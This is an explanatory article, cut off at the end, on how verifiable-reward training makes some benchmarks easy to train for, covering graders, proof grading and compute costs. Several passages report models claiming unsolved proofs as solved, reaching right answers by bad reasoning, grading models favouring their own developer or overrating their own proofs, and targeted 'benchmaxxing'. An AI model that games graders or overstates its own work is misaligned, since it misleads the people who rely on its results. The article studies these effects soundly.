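# Which benchmark tasks are easiest to train AI models on, and how that distorts comparisons

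## How a benchmark task becomes a training task

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that developers and researchers use to measure and compare AI models. One benchmark may contain a few dozen competition maths problems, and another several hundred faults in real computer programs that a model has to repair. People tend to treat the scores like exam results, as a sample of what a model can do more widely. How reliable the scores are for that purpose depends on how the developer prepared the model. Some benchmark tasks are much easier to turn into practice material than others, so models get far more practice at those kinds of task, and their scores reflect the practice as well as the ability.

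Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a preliminary comparison of AI progress in several fields, including contest maths, software, operating a computer by mouse and screen, and Tesla's self-driving cars. In a 2025 online comment, one reader replied that they would have expected self-driving to improve slowest and contest maths fastest. The reader called solving hard maths problems "just about the easiest long-horizon task to train for". A long-horizon task is one that would take a person a long time. The reader's reasons were that the model handles only tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write) and no images, and that it needs no tools, internet connection, or code or game environment to act in. The reader added that the developer already has the right answers and that the model cannot get its reward by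 cheating.

The commenter had seen Kwa's figures before guessing and claimed no confidence in the guess, so it is weak as a forecast. The list of properties is more useful because anyone can check it against how training works.

### How a model learns from graded attempts

*2025 LLM Year in Review* (Karpathy, 2025) lists three stages that all the laboratories used to train language models at the start of 2025. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it imitates examples of good answers, and in reinforcement learning from human feedback, it learns to give answers that people rate highly. During 2025 the laboratories added another major stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts each task many times, a program grades each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model towards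 the attempts that scored well.

Suppose the problem is to find the remainder when 7 to the power of 100 is divided by 13, which is 9. The training software gives the model this problem, say, eight times. The model picks its words partly at random, so the eight attempts differ. One may use the repeating pattern in the powers of 7, while another contains an arithmetic error. A verifier, here a few lines of code, finds the final number in each attempt and compares it with 9. A match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. The software then slightly changes the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, so that the wording of the successful attempts becomes more probable and the wording of the failed ones less probable. A training run repeats this cycle over many problems.

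The verifier checks only the end result, so nobody has to write a worked solution for the model to copy, and training strengthens whatever working tends to come before a right answer. According to Karpathy, this is how models learned to break problems into intermediate steps and revisit their own mistakes. Earlier methods would have struggled to teach those habits because it was unclear what ideal working looks like for a language model. He says RLVR delivered so much capability per dollar that laboratories gave it computing power they had meant for pretraining, and he credits it with most of the progress of 2025. This is one well-placed observer's judgement, without figures, but it explains why the ease of building such tasks came to matter so much.

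How hard the software pushes on each attempt depends on the rest of the group. A common rule, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used in training its R1 model, gives each attempt an "advantage":

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the group's rewards spread around their mean. If 2 of the 8 attempts are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right attempt then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. The software pushes the model strongly towards each success and weakly away from each failure. Rarer successes get a stronger push. If 1 attempt in 8 succeeds, its advantage is about +2.65, whereas if 7 succeed, each gets about +0.38 and the single failure gets about −2.65.

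### Why the difficulty has to suit the model

When all eight attempts are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero. The developer has run eight attempts and the model has learned nothing from them. Some developers don't divide by the standard deviation, but the advantages are still zero when all the rewards are the same.

A useful training task must therefore be of middling difficulty for the model being trained, a condition that the 2025 comment leaves out. If a model has a pass rate of p on a problem (the share of its attempts that the verifier accepts), the chance that a group of eight attempts is mixed, with at least one success and one failure, is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. That chance is more than 99% for a pass rate of 50%, 57% for a pass rate of 10%, about 8% for a pass rate of 1%, and under 1% for a pass rate of 0.1%. The formula is symmetric,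 so a problem that the model solves 99 times in 100 is as wasteful as one that it solves once in 100. A developer can make some hard problems usable by sampling more attempts. With 64 attempts, a problem with a 1% pass rate gives a mixed group nearly half the time, but this takes eight times as much computation.

The useful range of difficulty also shifts as the model improves. Problems it used to solve occasionally become routine, and it starts to solve some that it never could before, though only occasionally. If the training set has no harder problems to add, improvement levels off after a fairly small number of training steps. Contest maths suits this kind of training because its problems range from school level to the international olympiads, so a developer can introduce harder ones as the model improves.

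People who design benchmarks look for much the same range of difficulty, because a test that every model passes or every model fails cannot distinguish between them. Nathan Lambert explains in *Lecture 12* of his course on training language models that as scores approach the ceiling, the only items left unsolved are the hardest ones and those with faulty answer keys, so the benchmark no longer distinguishes between models. METR (2026) says that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly makes tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage in one or two years. Such a task is slightly too hard to train on when it is published, and becomes trainable at about the time that model developers start quoting scores on it.

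### What a benchmark already supplies

Developers package a training task as an environment, which consists of the instructions, any files, tools or screens the task needs, and the verifier. A benchmark task comes with nearly all of this. Two well-known benchmarks show how much the test's designers have already done and what remains for a developer who wants to train on similar tasks. One is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for school students that AI researchers adopted as a test. The other is SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair faults in open-source software.

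| Part of the environment | AIME | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The text of the problem | A user's report of a fault |
| Files, tools, screens | None | The program's code and a computer system on which to run it |
| Verifier | Comparison with a known whole number | Tests that the repaired program must pass |
| What a developer must add | More problems with answers | More programs, each with faults, tests and a working installation |

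The main obstacle is that a benchmark has too few problems. The AIME has 30 new problems a year, and a long training run needs many thousands. More maths problems are easy to get. NuminaMath, a public collection in Lambert's references, contains 860,000 competition problems with solutions. A developer can also change the numbers in old problems, hire mathematicians to write new ones, or have a model generate them. None of these methods uses the benchmark's own test items, which would be test leakage, a separate fault. Training on problems closely similar to the test items is targeted training, and no AIME or SWE-bench rule forbids it.

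Anyone who publishes a benchmark therefore also publishes a pattern for training data. Karpathy gives this as the main reason he lost trust in benchmarks during 2025. He writes that they are "almost by construction verifiable environments", which makes them immediately susceptible to RLVR and to weaker forms of it that use synthetic data. In a typical weaker form, a model writes many solutions, a checker throws out the wrong ones, and the developer trains the model to imitate the rest. Karpathy also describes what people in the field call "benchmaxxing", in which teams inside the laboratories build training environments very similar to a benchmark's tasks until the model performs well across those tasks. The resulting model is highly skilled at tasks close to those a program can check and surprisingly weak at others. Karpathy calls the process inevitable, but he names no laboratory and measures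 nothing, so his review is better evidence that laboratories can train this way than of how much they do.

METR likewise notes that any task a program can grade can serve as a training environment, and that developers already train their models extensively with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). To build gradable tasks that don't overstate models' abilities at all, a benchmark designer would have to make more realistic environments than developers make for training, which METR calls hard. Keeping the test items secret gives only partial protection, because a developer who knows what kind of task is on the test can still build similar ones to train on.

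The most popular benchmarks are likely to be among the easiest to train for. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that virtually all the popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet four of his five conditions for answers that are easy to verify, and that a benchmark failing those four would struggle to become popular. Researchers want tests they can run quickly and score without dispute, and people training models want the same. The remaining condition is a graded reward, which ranks good solutions above middling ones. Most benchmarks lack this because they mark each answer right or wrong, but Wei points out that averaging those results over many examples gives a continuous measure.

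Some benchmarks are already available as training environments. Lambert points to the Environments Hub of the company Prime Intellect, which offers more than 2,500 environments that double as benchmarks. They include AIME and also Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands to a computer. Lambert sees the field moving towards writing each environment once and using the same code for training and measurement. The ready-made AIME environment shows that the conversion takes no special effort, though it does not prove that any leading laboratory trained on it.

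Karpathy's "almost" leaves room for benchmarks without an answer key, such as Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' replies and vote for the better one. Developers could train for these too, but by a different method. Lambert notes that the first open-ended chat tests imitated the reinforcement learning from human feedback that developers were using at the time, and Karpathy lists Arena users' upvotes among the things training optimises. He also describes the human-feedback stage as short compared with RLVR, because RLVR's objective rewards allow much longer training. Benchmarks that rest on human judgement are therefore harder to train for at length.

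A little targeted training might be enough to move the headline figure from METR's benchmark, a model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the model completes half the time. *How to game the METR plot* objects that people draw sweeping conclusions from just 14 tasks. Its example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on the plot when METR first published it in March 2025. The model succeeded at roughly 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours and at none lasting two to four, and METR estimated its horizon at 59 minutes by fitting a curve to its results. Because the benchmark has so few long tasks, a developer could train a model on similar ones and raise its horizon noticeably with a handful of extra successes. This is an inference from the sample size, not evidence that anyone has done so. METR acknowledged in its 2026 note that its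 suite of about 170 tasks was starting to have too few long ones, and planned to add more.

### Why developers train on these tasks

Developers sometimes try to raise benchmark scores for their own sake, as the word "benchmaxxing" suggests. Scores appear in every release announcement, and customers and investors read them. Lambert reports that laboratories work to raise their results on about 50 priority benchmarks and then publish a selection of those results.

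A developer may equally want the skill itself. A company that sells a programming assistant needs a model that can repair faulty software, so it builds environments in which models practice doing so. It would build much the same environments even if SWE-bench did not exist, but they will closely resemble SWE-bench because the benchmark is based on the same job.

Developers also train on benchmark tasks because they are convenient. Many older benchmarks include both a test portion and a training portion that their designers meant others to use. Lambert mentions MATH, a set of competition problems, and GSM8K, a set of school word problems, whose training portions were good enough to be crucial for a time. He says a laboratory that does not track its score on those benchmarks has every reason to train on that material. The properties in the 2025 comment also make tasks convenient. Maths problems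 with known answers need no images, tools or simulated computer, so a team that simply wants its model to reason better will choose them first.

Outsiders can seldom tell these motives apart. Lambert notes that no laboratory discloses which public benchmarks it kept aside for measurement and which it tried to improve on. But the motive matters less than it might seem when interpreting a score. Suppose three developers each give a model a million practice attempts at contest maths, one to raise its score, one to make it a better mathematician, and one because the problems were free. If the problems and training are alike, the three models and their AIME results will be alike too.

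When a developer trains a model on contest maths because it wants that skill, the model does get better at contest maths, and the AIME score measures this correctly. The distortion arises because people usually infer more from the score. They take a maths score as a sign of general reasoning ability, or a programming score as a sign of how much office work a model could take over. Those inferences assume that the unmeasured skills improved in step with the measured one. Targeted training can improve the measured skill more than the others, even when the developer's intentions are honest. The size of the gap depends on transfer, the improvement that training brings on tasks different from those in the training set. If practice at contest maths made a model equally better at everything, the choice of training tasks would hardly matter.

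When gains from training for a benchmark don't fully transfer to other tasks, uneven training can make three kinds of comparison misleading. The first is between two models on the same benchmark, when their developers trained for it to different degrees. The second is between one model's results on two benchmarks, when one was much easier to train for. The third is between rates of progress in different fields, such as contest maths and self-driving, which Kwa compared.

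## Answers that can be checked automatically

Contest maths problems have known correct answers, but many other tasks have no answer key or too many acceptable answers to list. For those tasks, a developer needs another way to tell good attempts from bad ones.

### What makes an answer checkable

A verifier checks an answer using information the developer has stored about the task, such as an answer key or a set of tests. A task is verifiable with that information if the verifier's verdicts are nearly always right and cheap enough for a developer to collect millions of them. The verifier can err by accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a right one.

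In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, Jason Wei splits this requirement into five conditions:

- **Objective truth.** Everyone agrees on which solutions are good. Otherwise the verifier rewards one grader's taste.
- **Fast.** Checking a solution takes a few seconds, so training doesn't stall while it waits for verdicts.
- **Scalable.** Many checks can run at once. An expert who needs only a minute per answer still can't grade a thousand answers at the same time.
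- **Low noise.** The verdict closely follows the real quality of the solution. A test suite that misses most faults is fast and objective, but it rewards bad code.
- **Continuous reward.** The verifier can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them. One of Wei's examples is to find the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of side 1. Its size ranks every arrangement, so a slightly better one can earn slightly more.

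In November 2025 Karpathy gave a shorter list of conditions, which apply to the whole environment. It must be resettable, so the model can start again; efficient, so it can make many attempts; and rewardable, so an automated process can score each one. Wei's five conditions all concern scoring, and together they explain what "rewardable" requires. Karpathy's list also considers whether the model can repeat the task many times. It is easy to check whether a sales call ended in a sale, but nobody can replay the call a thousand times with the same customer. A maths problem is easy to reset because the software just gives the model the same text again.

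Four of Wei's examples, one of them with and without its answer key, show how the conditions work in practice.

| Task | Stored information | How a program could check an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | The rules | Look for repeats in each row, column and box |
| Adding two 900-digit numbers | None | Do the sum itself |
| Contest maths problem, no key | None | Solve the problem again, with no guarantee of success |
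| Contest maths problem, with key | The right answer | Compare two numbers |
| Facts in an essay | Reference works, at best | Research each claim, perhaps for longer than the writing took |

Wei focuses mainly on the asymmetry between solving and checking. Sudoku is slow to solve and quick to check, whereas checking a 900-digit sum takes about as much work as doing it. Yet the sum would make a good training task, because a computer can check it almost instantly. For training, then, how quickly an answer can be checked matters more than how that compares with the time needed to solve the problem.

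An answer key makes the contest problem checkable without changing its wording. The blog post *Rethinking Verifiability* calls the key "privileged information", meaning information that helps the verifier and that nobody knows how to produce from the problem and the proposed answer alone. Whether a task is verifiable therefore depends on the information stored with it, which a developer can add. Wei describes this as front-loading, because someone solves the problem or writes the tests once and every later check takes little effort. For contest maths, the organisers have already done this work. Sometimes the added information helps only partly. If the task is to name a Dutch footballer, a list of famous ones speeds up checking but doesn't settle whether less famous names are correct.

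In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured how much an answer key helps a language model judge whether answers are correct. They collected 1,000 questions, each with one right and one wrong answer written by a model, and had people confirm which was which. Qwen3-32B judged 95.8% of the answers correctly with the key and 78.9% without it, where guessing would score 50%. Without the key, accuracy fell by between 5.6 and 19 percentage points for eleven of the twelve models tested this way. The exception was a very small model that did no better than guessing even with the key.

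### The argument for a verifier's law

Wei derives what he calls verifier's law from these conditions. It holds that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify.

He begins with the history of deep learning, in which researchers have managed to optimise virtually anything they could measure. He adds that being able to verify solutions amounts to being able to build a reinforcement learning environment. In his account, neural networks learn most when the five conditions hold, because training can then take many steps, each carrying a lot of information. Finally, he says that nearly all popular benchmarks meet his first four conditions, and that AI has so far solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed.

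Training also requires problems of a suitable difficulty, which the premise about environments leaves out. In *Big-Math*, Albalak, Phung and colleagues (2025) found that the small model Llama-3.1-8B could solve almost none of the competition problems in two collections, Omni-MATH and HARP. They concluded that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) was unlikely to work for that model on those problems, even though they came with answers.

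"Proportional" also implies a measurement that no one has made. Verifiability has no unit, the five conditions have no common scale, and Wei offers no data relating them to how easy a task is to train on. A more defensible version is that, other things being equal, more checkable tasks are easier to train on.

The benchmark record is the weakest premise in the argument. If researchers pick benchmarks because they are checkable, as Wei suggests, the solved ones will be checkable whether or not checkability helped. Developers also put more effort into popular benchmarks, which could explain much of the progress on them, so a fair test would need a comparison group of hard-to-check tasks that received as much effort. The claim that AI will solve every checkable task that is possible to solve is also hard to refute, since a defender can always call an unsolved task impossible or ask for more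 time. Wei does give a rough deadline, though, expecting AI to solve any solvable problem that meets all five conditions "in the next few years".

Even apart from benchmark results, a model should learn more from many attempts that take few resources and are graded accurately than from a few that take more and are graded unreliably. Developers evidently believe this, because they discard or rewrite large amounts of training material to suit the verifier.

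### How the verifier shapes the training set

Albalak and colleagues built a large public set of maths problems for reinforcement learning. They started with 643,374 problems from existing collections and ended with 251,122. Each problem had to have a single correct answer that was hard to guess and took a form such as a number or a formula. Their filters matched 233,907 problems, some for more than one reason.

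| Kind of problem | Number matched | Reason for removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 117,018 | A model can guess the answer |
| Several parts | 87,984 | No settled way to reward a partly right answer |
| Proof | 40,509 | No quick way to check a proof in ordinary language |
| Near-duplicate | 27,952 | Too much repetition |
| Yes/no | 5,375 | A model can guess the answer |
| True/false | 949 | A model can guess the answer |

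They recovered part of this material by using a language model to rewrite multiple-choice questions as open-ended ones, 47,010 of which are in the final set.

In another filter, applied to most of the material, Albalak and colleagues kept a problem only if one of two Llama models reached the listed answer at least once. This removes many problems whose listed answer is wrong, but they acknowledge that it probably also removes the hardest problems whose listed answer is right.

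The filtering changed the mix of problems as well as the number. One large collection of olympiad problems, which had supplied three-quarters of the proof problems, fell from 23% of the original material to 17% of the final set, even counting the rewritten questions. Machine-written problems at primary-school level rose from 24% to 33%. Training on the final set therefore involves proportionally less olympiad maths and no proofs, except any the filters missed.

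For *DAPO*, a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used only maths problems with integer answers. Maths answers can also be formulas or expressions, but programs that compare formulas make mistakes. The team therefore selected problems and had a language model rewrite the questions so that every answer was an integer, as on the AIME, a US maths competition. They kept about 17,000 problems and don't report how many they left out. Training on this set, which shared the test's answer format, raised a model's score on the 2024 AIME from nearly 0% to 50%.

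The paper's worked example asks for the smallest x that satisfies x² + y² − 22x − 16y + 113 = 0. The stored answer is 11 − 2√6. The rewritten question gives the answer's form as k − m√n and asks for k + m + n, which is 11 + 2 + 6 = 19.

The stored answer is wrong. Completing the square gives (x − 11)² + (y − 8)² = 72, so the smallest x is 11 − √72, or 11 − 6√2. But 11 + 6 + 2 also happens to be 19, so the verifier would reward both the right value and the wrong one. It would reject an answer based on 11 − √72, because 11 + 1 + 72 is 84, although the question never asks for the root in its simplest form. One example doesn't show how common such faults are, but an integer carries less information than the expression it replaces, so making answers easier to compare can add a different kind of noise.

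The pressure to use numerical answers is understandable, because rule-based programs handle other formats badly. Yan and colleagues tested math-verify, a widely used program of this kind. It correctly judged 83.6% of numerical answers, 72.0% of algebraic expressions, 19.4% of multiple-choice answers and 8.6% of answers in words. Half the answers in the test were wrong, so a program that rejected everything would have scored 50%. The two lowest figures therefore probably include many cases in which the program failed to read the answer.

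### Final answers and proofs

A proof has to justify every step, and two correct proofs of the same theorem may have no sentences in common, so graders can't check a proof by comparing it with an answer key. Checking only the final answer avoids this problem, but it also rewards models that reach the right number by bad reasoning.

In spring 2025 the gap between the two skills was very wide. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 leading models on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a contest of six proof problems. Students qualify for it partly through the AIME, on which the best models were already matching top human contestants. Each model tried every problem four times. Four graders with olympiad experience wrote the marking schemes, and two of them graded each problem, scoring every solution out of 7.

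The best model, a version of DeepSeek-R1 released after the contest, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, or 30%. Seven of the 11 models scored below 5%, and only one of their 168 solutions received full marks. The models' answers nearly always included a claim that the problem was solved. USAMO problems are harder than AIME problems in any format, which explains part of the gap.

Some of the mistakes, though, looked like effects of training on final answers. Developers usually tell models to put the answer in a box where the verifier can find it, and many models boxed an answer even when the problem asked only for a proof. One problem asked for all the whole numbers with a certain property. The model QwQ correctly worked out that every even number qualified, but then reasoned that it should box only the number 2. Models also checked a few small cases and asserted that the pattern held in general,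 which often produces the right answer when only the final number is graded.

These results are now out of date. Later in 2025, Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by writing complete, ordinary-language proofs for five problems. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which covers later contests, describes MathArena, a platform that tests models on maths. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports on a system built on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra and entered in the 2026 IMO, and the *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) covers unofficial attempts at the same problems.

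| Contest | Model or system | Result | How the proofs were graded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USAMO 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 30% | Human experts | Petrov and colleagues |
| Putnam 2025, for undergraduates | DeepSeek-v3.2-Speciale with a proof-search harness | 86% | Official jury, which knew that a model wrote them | *Beyond Benchmarks* |
| USAMO 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 98% | Three AI models, then human review of every solution | *Beyond Benchmarks* |
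| IMO 2026 | Nemotron system | 30 of 42, one above the gold cutoff | Official IMO graders | Moshkov and colleagues |
| IMO 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | All six problems solved | A different AI model, with three past medallists reviewing its audits | *AutoFyn Technical Report* |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the contests differ in difficulty and the harnesses allow different amounts of searching. The Nemotron system, for example, began each problem with 384 attempts. *Beyond Benchmarks* also warns that contests this small can't reliably rank models, though they can track the field's progress. But a rise from 30% to 98% on successive editions of the same contest is far too large to be explained by the choice of problems. The official grades matter most, because they don't rely on one AI model to grade another's proof.

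### Grading models and rubrics

To train on tasks without an answer key, a developer can use a language model as the verifier, which reads the whole answer and scores it. A rubric makes the scoring more consistent by listing what a good answer must contain and how many points each part earns, as the USAMO graders' marking schemes did. The grading model then answers several narrow questions, such as whether the proof establishes a particular lemma, instead of one broad one. When the Nemotron system chose which proofs to submit, its judges first listed the milestones that a complete solution needed and then gave each proof a mark from 0 to 7.

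Training on proofs works much as it does on problems with an answer key. Moshkov and colleagues selected 9,597 proof problems that their model solved in one to three of four attempts, as judged by another model. During training, the model wrote 16 proofs for each problem, and a grading model scored them. Grading used 16 of the 272 groups of processors, about 6%, so the computing power it needed was no great obstacle. For a second version of the model, trained by imitation, they used 15,879 problems from the Art of Problem Solving forum. Early in 2025, Albalak and colleagues had removed the proofs from their own material from that forum.

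Scores on a separate set of proof problems rose quickly during the reinforcement learning, but GPT-5.5 graded the proofs, so the rise reflects one AI model's judgement of another. The official IMO result is stronger evidence, but it came from a system that combined three versions of the model with extensive search, and it doesn't show how much the reinforcement learning contributed.

Whether this kind of training works depends on how accurate the grader is. Grading models do well when there is an answer key and only the wording varies. In tests by Yan and colleagues, the better models correctly judged between 90% and 96% of ordinary answers. The same group built a harder set from cases on which five models had disagreed, and the best score on that set was 72.6%. Since 70.9% of the answers in it were wrong, a grader that rejected every answer would have done almost as well.

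A separate benchmark also called *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 3,989 questions in maths, physics, chemistry and biology. xVerify-9B-C, a model trained to check answers, was right about 91% of the time overall, but in maths it accepted only 54% to 65% of the correct answers, depending on how much it could write before its verdict. Training against such a verifier would push a model away from correct answers in an unusual form. When it gave a short verdict, the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct accepted 92% of the correct maths answers, but its verdicts as a whole were less accurate.

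Proofs are harder to grade, but AI models have become much better at grading them. In 2025 Petrov and colleagues gave three models the marking scheme and a verified solution and asked them to grade the USAMO proofs. The model o3-mini gave its own proofs an average of 19.5 points, while human graders gave them 0.9. The model o4-mini came closer to the human marks but favoured answers from OpenAI, its own developer. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that a jury of three models graded USAMO 2026 proofs from three models and came within one percentage point of the final mark for each. The human reviewers started from the jury's grades, which may have pulled their marks closer to the jury's. Individual judges were less reliable. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave Claude Opus 4.6's proofs 66%, while the final mark was 47%.

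A jury of models helps when its members make different mistakes. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) combines three cheap models by majority vote, chosen partly because one tends to mark too generously and another too harshly. But voting can't correct a mistake all the judges share. At the 2026 IMO, the Nemotron system's own verifier and a separate jury of models both put its total at about 32 points, while the official graders gave it 30. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, the two the system failed to solve. The official graders gave it 2 points out of 14 on those problems, and the models gave it about 4.

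Grading errors do more damage when a model trains on hard problems than the grader's overall accuracy suggests. Suppose a grading model accepts 90% of correct proofs and 10% of incorrect ones. If 50 of a model's 100 attempts at a problem are correct, the grader rewards 45 correct proofs and 5 incorrect ones. If only 10 are correct, it rewards 9 of each, so half the rewards go to incorrect proofs. As a model moves on to harder problems, its grader has to improve too, or training will reinforce the bad arguments that the grader tends to accept.

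### Does checkability still predict progress?

In May 2026, the strongest model on MathArena no longer did worse on proofs than on final answers. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 97% on the 2026 AIME and 98% on the proof-based 2026 USAMO. Other models still did worse on proofs. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 78% on final-answer contests and 47% on the USAMO, and the open model DeepSeek-v4-Pro scored 76% and 61%. The old division between final answers and proofs did predict which skill models would gain first, and the leading models caught up on proofs within about a year. Training with grading models may account for much of that improvement, though some of it could be transfer from practice on final answers.

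Two other MathArena tests show more clearly that progress on a task doesn't depend only on how easily answers can be checked. One asks for proofs of recent research results in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Few tasks have a better verifier, yet GPT-5.5 scored only 17%. This doesn't refute Wei's rule about ease of training, because the problems are extremely hard and a single one may need thousands of lines of code. But a reliable verifier was not enough to produce a high score at that time.

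The other test makes a statement from a research paper false and asks the model to prove it. Grading is easy because the judge only has to check whether the model claims to have a proof, and the MathArena team found its judge almost perfectly accurate. Even so, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 4.5% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 16% and GPT-5.4 38%, before GPT-5.5 reached 72%. A likelier explanation than difficulty is that training sets like Big-Math contain only problems that have an answer, so a model is never rewarded for replying that the task is impossible. If so, the low scores reflect what developers chose to train on, and a developer could easily build a training environment to raise them.

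Olympiad maths also suits grading by a model, because experts largely agree on what counts as a proof and the grader can often work from a known solution. Wei's first condition, objective truth, therefore holds even where no program can compare the answer with a key. For an essay or strategic advice, experts may disagree about which answer is better, and a more accurate grader can't settle that. A developer can still write a rubric and train against it, but the model then learns to satisfy the people who wrote the rubric. Tasks like these are where checkability is most likely to keep predicting which skills lag behind.

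## Text-only tasks and tasks without tools

Two tasks can be equally easy to check but cost very different amounts to train on. Contest maths and software repair both have automatic verifiers, but a maths problem is a few lines of text that the model answers in one go, while a repair needs a working copy of the software and often dozens of commands. Contest maths needs neither images nor tools, as noted in the 2025 comment. Tools are external systems that the model operates, such as a command line, a web browser or a search engine. Omitting either images or tools lowers the cost of each attempt, and a developer may pay for millions of attempts.

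### What a developer pays for in one attempt

When a model trains on a maths problem, nearly all the computation goes into the model's own writing, and checking the answer takes almost no time. The developer's GPUs, the processors that run the model, generate the attempt token by token and process it again when the training software adjusts the model. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that their maths questions averaged 122 tokens, and that the maths examples they used for fine-tuning averaged 6,094.

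A software task requires extra computing work at every stage. Before the model begins, the training system starts a sandbox, an isolated environment where the model can run commands without damaging anything outside it. The sandbox is usually a container, which bundles a program with the other software it needs, and the system must load those files from storage. The model then issues commands one at a time, waiting for each result before choosing the next. At the end, the verifier runs the tests. The system then discards the container because the next attempt has to start from the same clean state.

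A sandbox waiting for the model's next command uses little processing power but a lot of memory. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform that runs DeepSeek's sandboxes. In a week's sample, about 90% of the sandboxes used no more than 5% of the processing power they had requested, because they spent most of their time waiting. This has let DeepSeek run 3,200 containers on one machine. But each sandbox has to keep its files and running programs until the attempt ends. The median container lasted 17.4 minutes, and the longest-lived 1% lasted more than three hours.

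Images add processing too. A model that operates a computer from screenshots needs a new one after nearly every action, and it has to convert each one into a form it can process alongside text. If a screenshot takes up 1,000 tokens, a 50-step task adds 50,000 tokens of input. But a full written description of a complicated web page can take up even more tokens than a screenshot.

### A million attempts at each

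To see how these costs add up, suppose a developer pays $5 per million tokens to generate attempts and learn from them. A maths attempt takes 6,000 tokens. A software attempt takes 50,000 tokens and 20 minutes in its own container, including the time to run the tests. Each task gets 100 attempts, so a million attempts need 10,000 tasks.

The maths problems come from a free collection. The containers cost 33 cents an hour, the rate in *Change2Task* (2026), which turns past software changes into training tasks. Each software environment costs $19.66 to build, the figure *daVinci-Env* (2026) reports for an automated method.

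| Item | Million maths attempts | Million software attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | $30,000 | $250,000 |
| Container time | None | $111,000 |
| Building 10,000 tasks | Close to nothing | $197,000 |
| Total | About $30,000 | About $558,000 |

The software attempts cost nearly 19 times as much, mostly because they are longer and their tasks have to be built. Container time is the smallest of the three costs, even though the containers run for a combined 333,000 hours.

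The maths total is close to that of a real training run. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, for 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts. Guo and colleagues estimate the cost at $202,000, assuming a GPU rents for $2 an hour. That is about 4 cents an attempt, or $38,000 per million, for a mixture of maths, programming, science and logic problems.

The software total is much less certain because it depends on how much the model writes. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 500,000 tokens per attempt at $15 per million, or $7.50 per attempt. At the same price per token for maths, the software attempts in the example would cost about 87 times as much as the maths attempts.

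Mechanize builds training environments and uses its estimate to argue that developers should pay more for good ones. It assumes 64 attempts at each task in each of five training runs, which comes to $2,400 in computing per task. A cheap, faulty task would therefore waste far more than its price. The company says DeepSeek-R1's training used 64 attempts per question, but Guo and colleagues report 16. With 16, Mechanize's calculation gives $600 per task.

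### Why DeepSeek did less training on software

Training also slows down when each attempt takes a long time. Guo and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they had not applied large-scale reinforcement learning extensively to software engineering because long evaluation times made training inefficient.

Judging by DeepSeek's own figures, the delay could have been serious. R1-Zero produced its attempts in rounds of 8,192. The run took about 198 hours for 650 rounds, or roughly 18 minutes a round. Suppose that 1% of software attempts last more than three hours, as DeepSeek's containers did in 2026. If each round ends only when its slowest attempts finish, every round takes over three hours, and the whole run takes more than 81 days instead of eight.

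R1's results were uneven in the expected way. DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model as its earlier chat model, V3, so comparing the two shows roughly what the extra training added.

| Benchmark | Task | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Contest maths | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | Short programs for contest problems | 36.2% | 65.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to existing software | 42.0% | 49.2% |

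The last two rows are the more useful comparison because both tasks involve writing code and have automatic tests. A contest program is short and stands alone, while a repair needs an installed copy of a whole project. R1 gained about 30 percentage points on the contest task and 7 on the repair task. Guo and colleagues expected the next version to do better on software tasks because their software training data was still very limited. But R1's training data did include about 8,000 bug-fixing problems, and long written reasoning may help more with contest puzzles, so limited data may not explain the whole difference.

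One proposed remedy was to train the model to imitate successful attempts at software tasks. The other was asynchronous evaluation, in which training continues on the finished attempts while the slow ones are still running.

Huang and colleagues describe training systems that replace finished attempts continuously, so a few slow ones no longer hold up the rest. One unit of DeepSeek's platform, with about 160 machines, now runs around 3 million sandboxes a day. In two days it runs more sandboxes than R1-Zero made attempts in all of its training, although DeepSeek uses some of them for testing. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that training V4.1 raised demand to millions of sandboxes at once.

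### Storing and building the environments

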